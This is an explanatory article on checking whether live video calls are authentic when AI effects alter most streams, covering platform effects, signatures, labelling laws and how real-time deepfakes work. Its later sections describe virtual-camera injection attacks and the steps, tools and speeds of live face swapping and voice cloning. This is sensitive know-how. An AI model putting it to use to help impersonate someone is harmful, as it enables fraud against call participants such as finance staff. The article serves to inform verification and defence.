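# Verifying the authenticity of live video when AI processes every stream

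## How a video call reaches the screen and where AI alters it

Verifying live video means checking, during a call or broadcast, whether the picture supports what a viewer concludes from it, usually that a particular person is at the other end and is saying these words now. People long took this for granted because almost nobody could forge a talking face in real time. Software can now do so, producing a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered video or audio of a person doing or saying something they did not.

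Machine-learning models alter honest video calls too, so a viewer can't judge whether a call is authentic just by asking whether the picture has been altered. The models remove noise, crop the frame, blur the background, smooth skin and, in some products, redraw the whole face. AI-mediated video, which is video that a machine-learning model has altered or generated between the camera and the viewer, therefore includes many ordinary meetings. Authenticity has to be divided into separate claims (integrity, origin, presence, identity and fidelity), and which of them a viewer can still check depends on what happens to a frame on its way from the camera to the screen.

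### From the lens to the calling app

A video call is a rapid series of still pictures, or frames, often 30 a second, which gives each stage about 33 milliseconds before the next frame arrives. The camera's sensor captures the frame first, on most cameras through a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters, so each point measures only one colour. The image signal processor, a chip or part of one, estimates the two missing colours at each point from its neighbours, so two thirds of the colour values are estimates even in a frame with no effects added. It then reduces noise and corrects exposure and colour balance.

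The operating system then presents the camera to applications as a device they can open, which makes this a convenient place to insert AI effects. Microsoft's *Windows Studio Effects Overview* describes how Windows does this on computers with a neural processing unit, a chip for running AI models. Windows adds its effects to the camera's output and offers applications the resulting "composite" camera in place of the real one, so the user still sees a single camera in the list. The effects include background blur, automatic framing, relighting and gaze correction. The milder gaze setting corrects for looking down from the camera to the screen, and the stronger "teleprompter" setting corrects for eyes moving across a text.

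Blur is off by default. Once the user switches an effect on, it applies to every app that opens the camera, including apps whose developers did not plan for it. An app's own blur button can therefore show "off" while the background is blurred. A developer who wants unaltered video has to check for each effect and disable it when the camera starts. Even then, the video may still include processing that the computer's manufacturer added in the camera or its driver, which Microsoft allows.

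Apple puts similar controls in a menu on the Mac. Apple's *Use video effects and mic modes during video calls on Mac* lists background blur, relighting, background replacement and a microphone mode that isolates the voice, all available in FaceTime and other companies' calling apps. It also describes reactions, such as balloons that fill the frame when a speaker holds up a victory sign.

On the iPhone, Apple went further and changed faces by default. FaceTime's eye-contact correction uses machine learning to "subtly adjust the position of your eyes and face", according to Apple's description, quoted in Wccftech's *Enable / Disable Eye Contact Feature in FaceTime for iPhone*. AppleInsider reported in 2020 that iOS 14 turned it on by default for the iPhone XS and later models. iDownloadBlog's *How to disable FaceTime eye contact correction on iPhone* also lists it as on by default, but unavailable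 on the iPad and Mac. The correction sometimes slightly warps the line across the eyes and nose, which is easier to see on people who wear glasses.

### What the calling app adds

Google Meet makes most framing changes by default but leaves most changes to the face up to the user. Google's *Improve your video & audio experience* lists automatic framing as on by default on desktops and laptops. Meet prompts underexposed speakers to turn on a lighting correction, which is on by default on two dedicated desk devices, according to Google's *Turn on automatic video lighting adjustment*. Users have to select the touch-up that smooths skin, lightens eye bags and whitens eyes. They also have to turn on AI makeup, which Google (2025) released with 12 looks. The makeup stays in place while the wearer sips coffee or touches their face, so the software has to track the face from frame to frame.

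Google (2023) described "studio look", which reduces noise and sharpens a portrait, as "available by default", a phrase that can mislead because the user still has to turn the effect on. Studio look runs in Google's cloud and corrects for low light or a poor webcam. Meet also favours cloud processing for some other effects when eligible customers use virtual desktops or computers with four processor cores or fewer. The picture from a cheap laptop may therefore first be altered on a Google server. The server can do this only if it has the picture in readable form, which end-to-end encryption would prevent.

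Calling apps process sound more automatically than the picture. Golestaneh (2022), in *Expanding background noise suppression across platforms and scenarios*, reported that Microsoft Teams had made machine-learning noise suppression the default on Windows, Mac and iOS after experiments in which complaints about background noise fell by 32%. It had become the most widely used AI feature in Teams. The model removes sounds that do not resemble speech, which ruined music lessons, so Microsoft added a music detector that alerts users and offers a different mode. In *Noise suppression for dial-in participants in Teams audio conferences* (2025), Microsoft announced that from September 2025 it would also suppress noise for people who join by telephone. This is on by default, and users cannot control it.

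AI also adds names to video from meeting rooms. Microsoft's *Enhanced IntelliFrame with AI data channel for intelligent cameras* (2026) describes a worldwide update, scheduled for October and November 2026, in which certified room cameras frame the active speaker faster and Teams recognises and labels each person in the room. The update is on by default. Software infers each name, but a remote viewer may well take it as fact.

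Zoom offers the most complete replacement of the speaker. Its guide to avatars (Zoom, 2026) describes photorealistic three-dimensional figures generated from a user's photograph. The user passes an identity and liveness check, which may involve blinking or moving the head, and chooses an outfit. During the meeting, face detection on the device uses the camera feed to animate the avatar's expressions and head movements, but the other participants never see that feed. A small watermark identifies the figure as an avatar, and administrators decide who may use one.

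Zoom so far offers translated speech with matching lip movements in recorded video but not in live calls. Users of Zoom Clips, its tool for short recordings, can have an avatar deliver a script in up to two further languages with synchronised lips. For meetings, Zoom (2026) announced a voice translator in March that replaces only the sound.

### Compression, relay and display

Uncompressed full-HD video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, but a call can carry only a few million. The encoder therefore sends an occasional complete picture, describes later frames mostly as blocks that have moved, with small corrections, and drops detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. This conventional signal processing is always on. Martin Steinebach, who heads media security and forensics at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, points out that compression removes the image artefacts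 that earlier deepfake detectors relied on, while blur filters and network fluctuations add disturbances that a detector must learn to ignore. Teams adjusts resolution further on weak computers, in an "efficiency mode" that Microsoft (2026) turned on by default.

Researchers are also developing generative face video coding, in which the sender transmits a reference image of the speaker and then only a compact description of how the face moves. A generative model at the receiving end draws each frame. The survey *Generative Models at the Frontier of Compression* (2025) lists proposals from 2024 to the international committee on video coding standards, including one for a message that carries the position of the pupils. If calling companies adopt such a scheme, the faces of genuine callers will also be synthetic.

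The encoded frame travels over the network. Two callers may connect directly, but in a group call each participant usually sends the stream to a relay server, which forwards it to the others. The receiving device decodes the frame and may alter it again. Petri's *Microsoft Teams Gets AI-Powered Super Resolution Feature to Enhance Video Call Quality* describes a model that runs on the viewer's computer and enlarges low-resolution video when bandwidth is short. Microsoft enables it by default on Copilot+ PCs, its class of AI-capable laptops, when they are plugged in. Two people in the same meeting can therefore see different detail in the same face, and neither version exists on the speaker's computer.

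### Removing, inventing and redrawing

Some of these processes limit what a viewer can conclude more than others. Noise suppression, cropping and background blur remove information. Blur may hide a bookshelf behind the speaker, for example, but it leaves the speaker's mouth where the camera recorded it. The risk is that viewers miss something relevant, such as a second voice that a filter suppresses or a person beside the speaker who is cropped out.

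Upscaling and low-light repair fill in detail that is plausible given the model's training examples. This rarely matters for a face, but it can matter a good deal for a document held up to the camera, because a blurred 3 may come out as a crisp 8.

Gaze correction, makeup and avatars redraw the person. Gaze correction gives a false impression of where the speaker was looking, which an interviewer or a bank clerk may be watching for. With an avatar, the camera supplies only the movement, and a stored photograph supplies the whole visible face. A criminal's face swap works in much the same way, except that the photograph is of someone else, which a viewer cannot tell from the pixels. Zoom's safeguards against misuse therefore lie outside the face itself, in the check at enrolment and the watermark.

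By default, makers mostly turn on only the processing that removes things, and they let users choose whether to turn on redrawing. FaceTime's eye contact feature is the notable exception, and super resolution, which invents detail, can also be on by default.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Cryptography offers a strict test of whether data has changed. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number called a hash. Suppose a picture has four pixels with brightness values 20, 9, 30 and 2. A toy hash function multiplies the values by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The sum is 20 + 18 + 90 + 8 = 136, so the hash is 4. If a noise filter changes the 9 to a 10, which no viewer would notice, the sum becomes 138 and the hash becomes 6.

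A digital signature links the hash to the holder of a private key. In this example, the private key is 7, and the signer publishes a public key made up of 3 and the divisor 33. To sign, the signer raises the hash to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The original picture's hash is 4, and 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. That number is the signature, and it travels with the picture. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the original hash. The filtered picture has the hash 6, so the check fails. It would also fail if a forger had changed the picture, so a failed check can't distinguish a filter from a forgery. Real systems use hashes of 256 bits or more and keys so long that working out the private key from the public one is meant to be infeasible.

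The signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed, but it doesn't name the holder. A certificate adds the name. It is a statement that the public key belongs to a particular website, company or device, signed by an organisation the verifier already trusts. Web browsers come with a list of such organisations.

*WebRTC Security Architecture* (Rescorla, 2021) describes how browsers use these tools in calls made with WebRTC, the family of standards for calls between browsers. When Alice calls Bob, her browser asks her permission to use the camera and prepares a message with a "fingerprint" that binds the call to a key pair, which the browser may have created for this one call. A signalling server, which introduces the callers to each other, passes the message to Bob's browser and returns his. The browsers then encrypt the sound and picture under the matching keys. Bob now knows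 that the stream comes from whoever holds the key behind the fingerprint. He relies on the calling site to tell him that this is Alice, unless a separate identity provider vouches for her, and Rescorla notes that this mechanism has not been widely adopted. None of these guarantees hold if an attacker compromises the browser.

### Where false video enters

Encryption protects the frame from the browser onwards, but impostors can act before that point. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera something false, such as a mask, a photograph or a screen playing a video. The sensor, the operating system and the calling app all work as designed, and a signature the camera applied to the frame would be valid.

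In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's output. The usual tool is a virtual camera, software that the operating system treats as a camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), a study of remote face verification, describes two versions of the attack. In the simple version, the impostor plays prepared images or videos of the legitimate user through the virtual camera. In the live version, a real camera films the impostor, and a deepfake program swaps the face before the virtual camera passes the picture on. An attacker who controls the computer can also modify the calling app.

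Many people use virtual cameras legitimately, for example to add effects or combine several sources into one picture. Microsoft's composite camera also sits between the physical camera and the app, as the impostor's tool does. An app that accepts every processed stream has no protection at this point, but refusing them all would turn away many genuine callers. Once the app accepts an injected frame, encryption protects it on the way to the victim like any other frame.

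### Calls and broadcasts

A one-way broadcast follows much the same path as a call, but with looser time limits. Conversation becomes awkward when the delay passes a few hundred milliseconds, so calling apps send small packets and generally do not wait long for lost ones. A typical internet broadcast cuts the video into segments of a few seconds. Servers make copies of each segment at several quality levels, and each viewer's player fetches the segments over ordinary web connections, which resend lost data. Viewers see events several seconds late, sometimes half a minute. Some products fall between the two. For example, Microsoft (2025) requires a special ultra-low-latency form of streaming for full-HD "town halls", which are large one-way meetings in Teams.

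Calls and broadcasts also differ in who controls the equipment and software. In a call, each speaker uses their own camera, operating system and effects, and the calling company supplies the app and the relay. A broadcaster chooses the cameras, mixing desk and encoder, so it can arrange to sign the output, for example under C2PA, the main open standard for recording where media came from. The platform that carries the broadcast usually re-encodes it after signing, which changes the data and breaks a simple signature. A broadcast's longer delay leaves time to check each segment before the viewer sees it. A call's delay is too short for that, but callers can interrupt the speaker and ask a question.

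## What can count as authentic when AI processing is normal

Honest and forged calls both reach the viewer through software that changes the picture, so a definition of authenticity has to settle which changes it tolerates. Lawmakers, standards bodies and philosophers have worked with several definitions, and a single example separates them quite well. Marta, a finance director, joins a video call to approve a supplier's invoice. The call could take six forms:

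- Software removes the hum of a fan.
- Software replaces her kitchen with a picture of an office.
- Software corrects her gaze, so that she seems to look into the lens.
- A system translates her Spanish into English, speaks it in a copy of her voice and redraws her lips to match.
- Marta appears as a photorealistic avatar that copies her expressions.
- Marta is somewhere else, and a fraudster is wearing her face.

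### Four standards and where they fail

Under the strictest standard, a picture is authentic only if its pixels haven't changed since capture. A hash can test this exactly, which is much of the standard's appeal. But all six of Marta's calls fail, and so would a call with every effect switched off, because the camera's chip estimates most of the colour values and the encoder discards detail. A looser standard that allowed these two steps would accept some forgeries, because a fraudster can point an ordinary camera at a screen playing a deepfake without any other processing.

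A more lenient standard allows any alteration that the software declares. C2PA, the coalition behind the standard of the same name, builds on this idea. Every signed record must state whether a program created the item or opened an existing one, and records for new content must also include a code for the kind of source. When a newspaper's picture editor crops a photograph, the new record lists the crop and refers to the original. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), programs can declare AI edits "both significant and minor".

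In a call, though, no single program can list all the processing. Windows may relight a face before the calling app opens the camera, and the viewer's laptop may add invented detail after the stream arrives. If every program declared its work, nearly every call would come with a notice about AI, and Marta's colleague would learn little from it. A caller could also deceive people even when the software's declaration is accurate. Software that puts Marta's face on a fraudster could truthfully declare that it had edited the face with a generative model, and the call would pass. The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) makes the same point about the EU's labels, which disclose artificial origin but don't guarantee the content.

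Many labelling laws let software alter anything as long as the meaning survives. For Marta's calls, this test gives roughly the answers most people would: removing the fan is fine, and putting her face on a fraudster is not. But the meaning of a picture depends on what the viewer wants to learn from it. A blurred background makes no difference to a colleague waiting for an approval, but it stops the invigilator of a remote exam from checking for notes on the wall. Similarly, the office shown behind Marta doesn't matter to the supplier but would mislead a tax inspector who has asked which country she works from. The viewer also can't apply the test, because that requires comparing the altered picture with an original that only the sender has.

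Under the most permissive standard, an image is authentic if a real, consenting person is moving and speaking through it, whatever it looks like. This has some merit, because Marta's colleague wants her decision, and she can give it as well through an avatar as in person. But the avatar would meet the standard even if it showed her alert and well on a day when she was seriously ill. A fraudster impersonating her would also meet it, being a real person who consents and controls the image. Requiring the person in control to be the person on screen would exclude the fraudster, but it would also exclude footage that everyone regards as genuine, such as a reporter's live stream of a minister who would rather not be on it.

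### The five claims

All four standards give one verdict on matters that can come apart. It is more useful to ask which of five claims the evidence supports:

- Integrity: the data have not changed since someone signed them. This covers nothing that happened before the signature.
- Origin: the data come from the stated device or software. C2PA distinguishes a "valid" record, which is intact, from a "trusted" one, whose signer is also on C2PA's list.
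- Presence: a person is there now, in front of the camera or driving the image.
- Identity: that person is who they seem to be.
- Fidelity: the picture and sound show what the person did and said.

A stream can have some of these properties without the others. If someone replays a genuine recording of Marta from last month, it shows the right woman doing what she really did, and only presence fails. If an impostor in a silicone mask sits in front of a camera that signs its output, integrity, origin and presence all hold, but identity fails. Fidelity can also be partial, since a call may reproduce someone's words accurately but misrepresent the room.

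Integrity and origin do not vary across Marta's six calls, because they depend on who signed the stream and with what, and a fraudster can sign too. The two standards based only on alterations do not distinguish the calls either, since all six fail the unaltered-pixel standard and all six pass the declaration standard if the software lists its edits. The remaining standards and claims give more varied results.

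| Version of the call | Meaning kept? | Marta in control? | Presence | Identity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the lost sound |
| Office background | Unless the place matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | True of Marta, false of the room |
| Gaze corrected | Unless her attention matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | True of her words, false of her eyes |
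| Speech translated, lips matched | If the translation is right | Only as far as she can check the English | Yes | Yes | False of her words and lips |
| Own avatar | If it copies her expressions well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly true of her movements, false of her appearance |
| Fraudster with her face | No | No | Yes | No | True of the fraudster's words and movements, false of the face |

An avatar and a face swap work in much the same way, but Marta's avatar differs from the fraudster's face swap because it shows the person who is really on the call. Her translated call is in some ways less accurate than the fraudster's, because it shows her saying English words that nobody said. It therefore meets the usual definition of a deepfake, although she agreed to it and may be grateful for it.

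Researchers have mostly used "deepfake" for the kind of processing that fraudsters use. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to extract definitions from 826 peer-reviewed papers, and checked by hand 120 cases in which the model's reasoning conflicted with its answer. Of the 659 papers that offered a definition, 95.3% covered the transfer of one person's identity to another, and only 9.1% covered changes that keep the person's identity the same. Deceptive purposes came up in 94.7% and harmless ones in 16.7%, with some papers covering both. The literature therefore has a lot on the last row of the table but little on gaze correction, translation or avatars.

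### How far a picture is evidence

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that most of what people know comes from what others tell them, and that recordings matter because they keep this testimony honest. People can use a recording to correct a false report, and anyone who knows that a recording may exist has a reason to report truthfully. Good fakes weaken both effects. The incentive to be truthful can suffer even if no fake ever fools anyone, because a speaker may still be able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

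AI processing adds to Rini's worry even when it isn't meant to deceive. If Marta's translated voice approves €90,000, she can say she meant €19,000 and blame the software. She may be right, or she may have said €90,000 and now regret it.

Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) describes the harm as a loss of information. A signal carries information about something when receiving it changes how probable that thing is, and it carries less if it often appears when the thing is false. Suppose a clerk receives 10,000 surprise payment requests in Marta's name, 1,000 of them genuine, and answers each by asking for a video call. The real Marta appears in 950 cases. If one impostor in a thousand can produce her live likeness, the 9,000 false requests yield 9 convincing fakes, and 950 of the 959 calls that show Marta are genuine, or 99%. If one impostor in twenty can do it, there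 are 450 fakes, and 950 of the 1,400 calls are genuine, or 68%. Marta's genuine calls are then weaker evidence of her identity, even though the calls themselves are the same.

Keith Raymond Harris replied in *Video on Demand* (2021) that such fears are overblown, because a video's power to persuade depends on its source as well as its content. Viewers may doubt a flawless video from a dubious source and believe a poor one from a trusted source, so well-placed trust can make up for much of the loss. Joshua Habgood-Coote added in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that people have long doctored photographs, and trust in recordings has always rested on social norms about making and using them.

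Harris's reply works well for a broadcaster with a reputation to lose, or for a call that the clerk places to Marta's office number. It works less well for an incoming call, where the impostor supplies both the face and the name under it, so the source is part of the forgery. The reply also doesn't refute Fallis's account, since knowing the source is just more information. The account also applies to each of the five claims separately. Noise removal barely weakens a call as evidence of identity, whereas an avatar's face is almost worthless as evidence unless someone trustworthy checked who enrolled.

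### Codes that describe without judging

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news, already classifies degrees of processing in a list of "digital source types", and C2PA programs use its codes. In the IPTC (2024) version, ordinary camera footage is "digital capture". "Algorithmically-altered media" covers corrections that leave the main content alone, such as sharpening and noise reduction, so the call without the fan belongs there. The office background makes the call a composite, and its code depends on whether the office is a photograph or a generated image. The avatar could count as "created using generative AI" or perhaps as a "virtual event recording", a category for live recordings of virtual events.

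If a generative model redraws Marta's eyes to correct her gaze, the natural code for the result is "Edited using generative AI", and the same code applies to a fraudster using her face. IPTC intended this. Its terms describe how someone made a media object, not what they intended, and it deliberately left out a term for deepfakes. Similarly, C2PA's guiding principles say its specifications should not include judgements about whether provenance data is good or bad, only about whether it is well formed, untampered with and attached to the right item. This lets newspapers, film studios and advertisers share one standard, though they would never agree on what counts as deceptive. It also leaves viewers to judge for themselves, and on a call they have only a few seconds to do so.

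### What labelling laws exempt

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative systems, to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. They need not mark output where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems professionally, must visibly disclose "deep fakes".

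The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples on both sides of that line. Noise reduction, minor cropping, sharpening, rescaling and obscured backgrounds count as standard editing or minor alteration. Face replacement, "substantial facial modification" and realistic speech in a specific person's voice must be marked. Removing the noise of Marta's fan and blurring a kitchen are therefore exempt, but her translated voice and the fraudster's face swap must be marked. Translated text is exempt, so English subtitles need no mark, even though the same words in a copy of her voice do. Gaze correction appears in neither list and could be treated as cosmetic or as facial modification. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment, and its guidelines do not bind courts.

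Under the Act, too, a person's consent and control do not make an image authentic. Its definition of a deep fake covers realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In the guidelines, authenticity concerns whether the content's source or the way it was made is what it purports to be, and truthfulness concerns whether its facts are right. Failing either test is enough, whatever the deployer intended. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results, which is a deep fake even if the executive approved every word. A company that sent Marta's avatar to a supplier would therefore probably have to label it.

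A provider may skip the mark on content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking is technically infeasible and the audience knows that AI is involved. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, but an unrecorded call with an avatar also seems to fit. DLA Piper notes that, under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, deployers should repeat the visible label at intervals during live video, for people who join late or see only a clip.

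Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, gave companies more time on high-risk systems but did not delay the main transparency duties. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported from Poland that the marking duty took effect that day, together with a ban on intimate deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

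The code of practice, which independent experts completed in June, is voluntary. Providers that follow it use at least two kinds of mark for most content, normally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as a way to show compliance. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all run large calling services.

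China began earlier and relies on labels that stay with the file. Measures that four agencies issued in March 2025 require both visible and hidden labels on synthetic text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also require the visible label on any synthetic file that a service lets users download or export. Enforcement began on 1 September 2025, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that the rules prohibit tampering with labels. China's older rules on "deep synthesis" require a conspicuous label when editing a face or voice significantly changes the features that identify a person, which is closer to a test of identity than of meaning.

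India's approach is closer to the European one. In February 2026, the government amended its rules for online intermediaries to require labels on material that software has created or altered in a way that would make viewers take it for a real person or event. Good-faith editing, including noise reduction and compression, is exempt if it does not materially change the substance or meaning.

California's AI Transparency Act depends more on the tool. Providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and must offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment set the law to take effect on 2 August 2026 and extended it to genuine footage. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed a record of capture as evidence that their footage is genuine.

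Little of this binds the people a caller most needs to worry about. The EU's rules exempt purely personal use, so Marta's brother may call her as an unlabelled avatar. A service that only transmits other people's content is not a deployer, so a calling company has no duty to label a face swap that reaches it through a virtual camera. Fraudsters have reason to remove labels. C2PA advises viewers to be cautious about content with missing credentials. That is reasonable for a news photograph, but on a video call it would for now cast doubt on nearly every honest caller.

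## How a face and voice are replaced during a call

An impostor on a video call usually changes only the face. In a live face swap, a real camera captures the room and the impostor's hair, hands and head movements, while software replaces the impostor's face with that of the target, the person being imitated. Other methods replace more of the picture. Reenactment animates a photograph of the target, and an interactive avatar needs no performer. Each method has its own delay and typical errors, and many technical defences check for one or the other.

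### The steps of a live face swap

The software first finds the face in the frame and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these landmarks to crop the face, then rotates and scales it to a standard position, because the later steps work best on upright faces of a fixed size.

Next, a face-recognition network turns a photograph of the target into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for any two pictures of the same person. Programs compare embeddings by cosine similarity: they treat each list as an arrow in space, multiply the two lists item by item, add up the products and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Many identity checks use the same comparison to match a selfie to a passport photograph. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026),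 in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, trained a swapping model partly by penalising low similarity between the generated face and the target's photograph, so the training directly optimised the number that such a check measures.

A generator network then draws a new face, using the expression, gaze, head angle and lighting from the impostor's cropped face and the identity from the target. The swap changes the image little. Luo and colleagues took 64 videos and swapped five faces into each, one of them the person's own as a control. The similarity scores varied by more than 0.75, but the average numerical difference from the original face, measured in the compressed form that video models work with, varied by less than 0.05. A mild blur that left the person recognisable produced a difference of about 0.15, at least as large as that from a visible change of identity. A test of how much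 a picture has changed could therefore rate a mild blur as a bigger alteration than a change of person.

The last step puts the face back. A mask gives each pixel a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the software computes

output = *w* × generated + (1 − *w*) × original.

The program blends the generated face into the original frame using a weight for each pixel. The weight is 1 in the middle of the face, where only the generated face shows, and falls gradually to 0 outside it, which avoids a hard seam. If a pixel on the jawline has brightness 120 in the generated face and 100 in the original, a weight of 0.5 gives 110. A second mask can exclude anything in front of the face, such as a hand. Some programs also sharpen the result. Deep-Live-Cam combines face detection, replacement and enhancement, according to *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual collection of deepfakes for testing detectors. A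 virtual camera then passes the finished frame to the calling app.

YouTube's camera filters follow nearly the same steps as a face swap. Vakunov and Svystun (2025), in *From massive models to mobile magic*, describe software that finds the face, cuts out a rotated crop, runs it through a small generative model and blends the result back into the frame, all on the user's phone. One of the effects, "Never blink", redraws the eyes. *RTFVE* (2026) improves poor webcam video with a face detector, an alignment step and a few good reference photographs. A face swap also uses a live face and reference photographs, but the photographs show someone else. Finding these components on a caller's computer, or their traces in the picture, is therefore not enough to show fraud.

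### One target or any target

Early face-swapping systems needed a separate model for each pair of people. Both faces shared one encoder, a network that reduces a face to a compact description of its expression and pose, but each person had their own decoder, which could draw only that person. The system made the swap by running the impostor's encoded expression and pose through the target's decoder. DeepFaceLive, an open-source program for webcams, still uses models trained in advance for a particular person. Training takes time and a lot of footage, but the model can learn the target's face from many angles.

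FaceFusion, another open-source program, needs only reference photographs, which it converts into embeddings. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested FaceFusion and DeepFaceLive at Brno University of Technology and noted that anyone can download ready-made DeepFaceLive models of public figures. An actor is therefore exposed to both kinds of program, while a finance director like Marta, with one portrait on the company website, is exposed mainly to programs like FaceFusion.

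A single portrait leaves out details such as the target's profile, teeth and the way their cheeks fold when they laugh, so the generator fills them in with something plausible. In both kinds of swap, the mannerisms are still the impostor's. A close colleague may notice this, but a bank clerk who has never met the target probably won't.

### Animating a photograph, a mouth or a voice

In reenactment, the impostor's movements drive a still picture of the target, and the whole visible head is synthetic. Li, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming*, separate movement from appearance in two parts. One network reduces the impostor's expression to a list of numbers. Another estimates a set of three-dimensional points on each head, along with the head's rotation, position and size. The software then computes

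*k* = *s* × *k*ₜ*R* + *t*,

where *k*ₜ holds the points of the target's head in a neutral position, and *R*, *t* and *s* are the rotation, position and size of the impostor's head. The result has the target's proportions and the impostor's nod, and a generative model draws the frame around it. Zoom's authorised avatars likewise combine a stored appearance with live movement.

The software has to generate anything the photograph doesn't show, and these details can drift. In PersonaLive, the clothing gradually changed until the software began keeping some of its earlier frames as extra references. *A Controllable 3D Deepfake Generation Framework with Gaussian Splatting* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional model of the head, made of many small translucent blobs, which should help with side views. It reached about 14 frames a second.

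Lip matching redraws only the mouth in existing footage to fit new speech. Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao is working on it for livestreams, where *TBDub* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier system produced unstable motion, altered the speaker's identity and lost detail inside the mouth. Lip matching takes little computing power, and *Lip Forcing* (2026) runs at up to 31 frames a second and *EfficientSync* (2026) at 166. But the person in the footage nods or looks away at the same moments whatever the victim asks, so lip matching suits a fake broadcast better than a fake conversation.

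Voice conversion changes the impostor's voice while keeping the words. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) uses three components: one extracts the content of the speech, another extracts the style of a reference recording, and a vocoder turns the combination into sound. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can imitate a speaker whose voice was not in its training data, even when the recording is in another language. If the software separates content from speaker imperfectly, some of the impostor's voice comes through, an error that Guo, Ning and colleagues (2025) call timbre leakage in *SynthVC*. An impostor can also type and let a cloned voice read the text aloud. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, writes in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that a few seconds of audio are now enough for a convincing clone.

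### Avatars without a performer

In a fully generated avatar, a language model generates the words, a speech model produces the voice and a video model draws the face. *UUBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems follow unspoken cues in conversation, describes several recent designs, including some that react visibly while the other person is talking and one that can run for an hour.

Generating a reply can take longer than generating the video that shows it. *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) needs about 2.6 seconds to show the first frame of a reply. The language and speech model takes 1.6 seconds of that, and the video model takes about half a second. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) uses one model to process incoming speech and generate both the spoken reply and the video. It responds in 0.55 seconds, which is close to a natural pause in conversation. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) raised the resolution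 without adding delay and can show hands, posture and nearby objects in addition to a close-up face.

An avatar of this kind presents a false identity and has no person behind it, whereas a face swap disguises someone who is actually on the call. The avatar also removes a practical limit on fraud, since each face-swapped call needs an impostor to sit through it.

### Speed, hardware and delay

A live system must keep up with the camera, which usually leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. It must also show the impostor's movements on screen with little delay. A system that processes frames in large batches can keep up with the camera but still have too long a delay.

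Frame-by-frame swapping does fairly well on both speed and delay. InSwapper, the one-photo model that the Brno researchers used in FaceFusion, ran at 28.6 frames a second and took 0.05 seconds per run in Luo and colleagues' tests on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. But it treats each frame separately, which can cause flicker. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in several passes, can process many frames together and produce steadier video, but the one that Luo and colleagues started from ran at only 1.8 frames a second. They made it more than ten times faster by cutting the number of passes to four and drawing only the region around the face. The resulting model, StreamingSwap, still takes 1.8 seconds to process each batch of nearly 40 frames. The software must first collect those frames from the camera, so the delay on a call would be longer. With the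 smallest batches, the computing time fell to 0.35 seconds, but the speed also fell, to 11 frames a second.

The older method therefore suits a conversation better, despite the flicker. Viewers of a live broadcast already see it several seconds late, so they would not notice a few more seconds of delay.

*MeanVC* (2025), a voice converter, delays sound by 211.5 milliseconds. It takes 160 milliseconds to collect a piece of speech and 51.5 to convert it on one core of a server processor, with no graphics card. Guo and colleagues report a delay of 77 milliseconds for SynthVC. *Zero-VC* (2026) doesn't wait for any future sound before converting, while comparable designs wait 40 to 60 milliseconds. An impostor who changes both face and voice has to delay the faster of the two to keep the lips and words in sync.

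The delays in the table are not strictly comparable. The figure for *Live Avatar* (2025), an avatar driven by sound, includes network delay, while the figure for *AVTR-1* (2026), an open avatar system for ordinary gaming graphics cards, is the time to the first frame.

| Method | System | Hardware | Speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, frame by frame | InSwapper, tested by Luo and colleagues | One RTX 4090 | 29 frames a second | 0.05 s |
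| Face swap, in batches | StreamingSwap, Luo and colleagues | One RTX 4090 | 21 frames a second | 1.8 s |
| Reenactment, 512 × 512 pixels | PersonaLive, Li and colleagues | One H100 data-centre chip | 16 frames a second, or 20 with a smaller decoder | 0.25 s |
| Voice conversion | *MeanVC* | One processor core | 3 times real time | 0.21 s |
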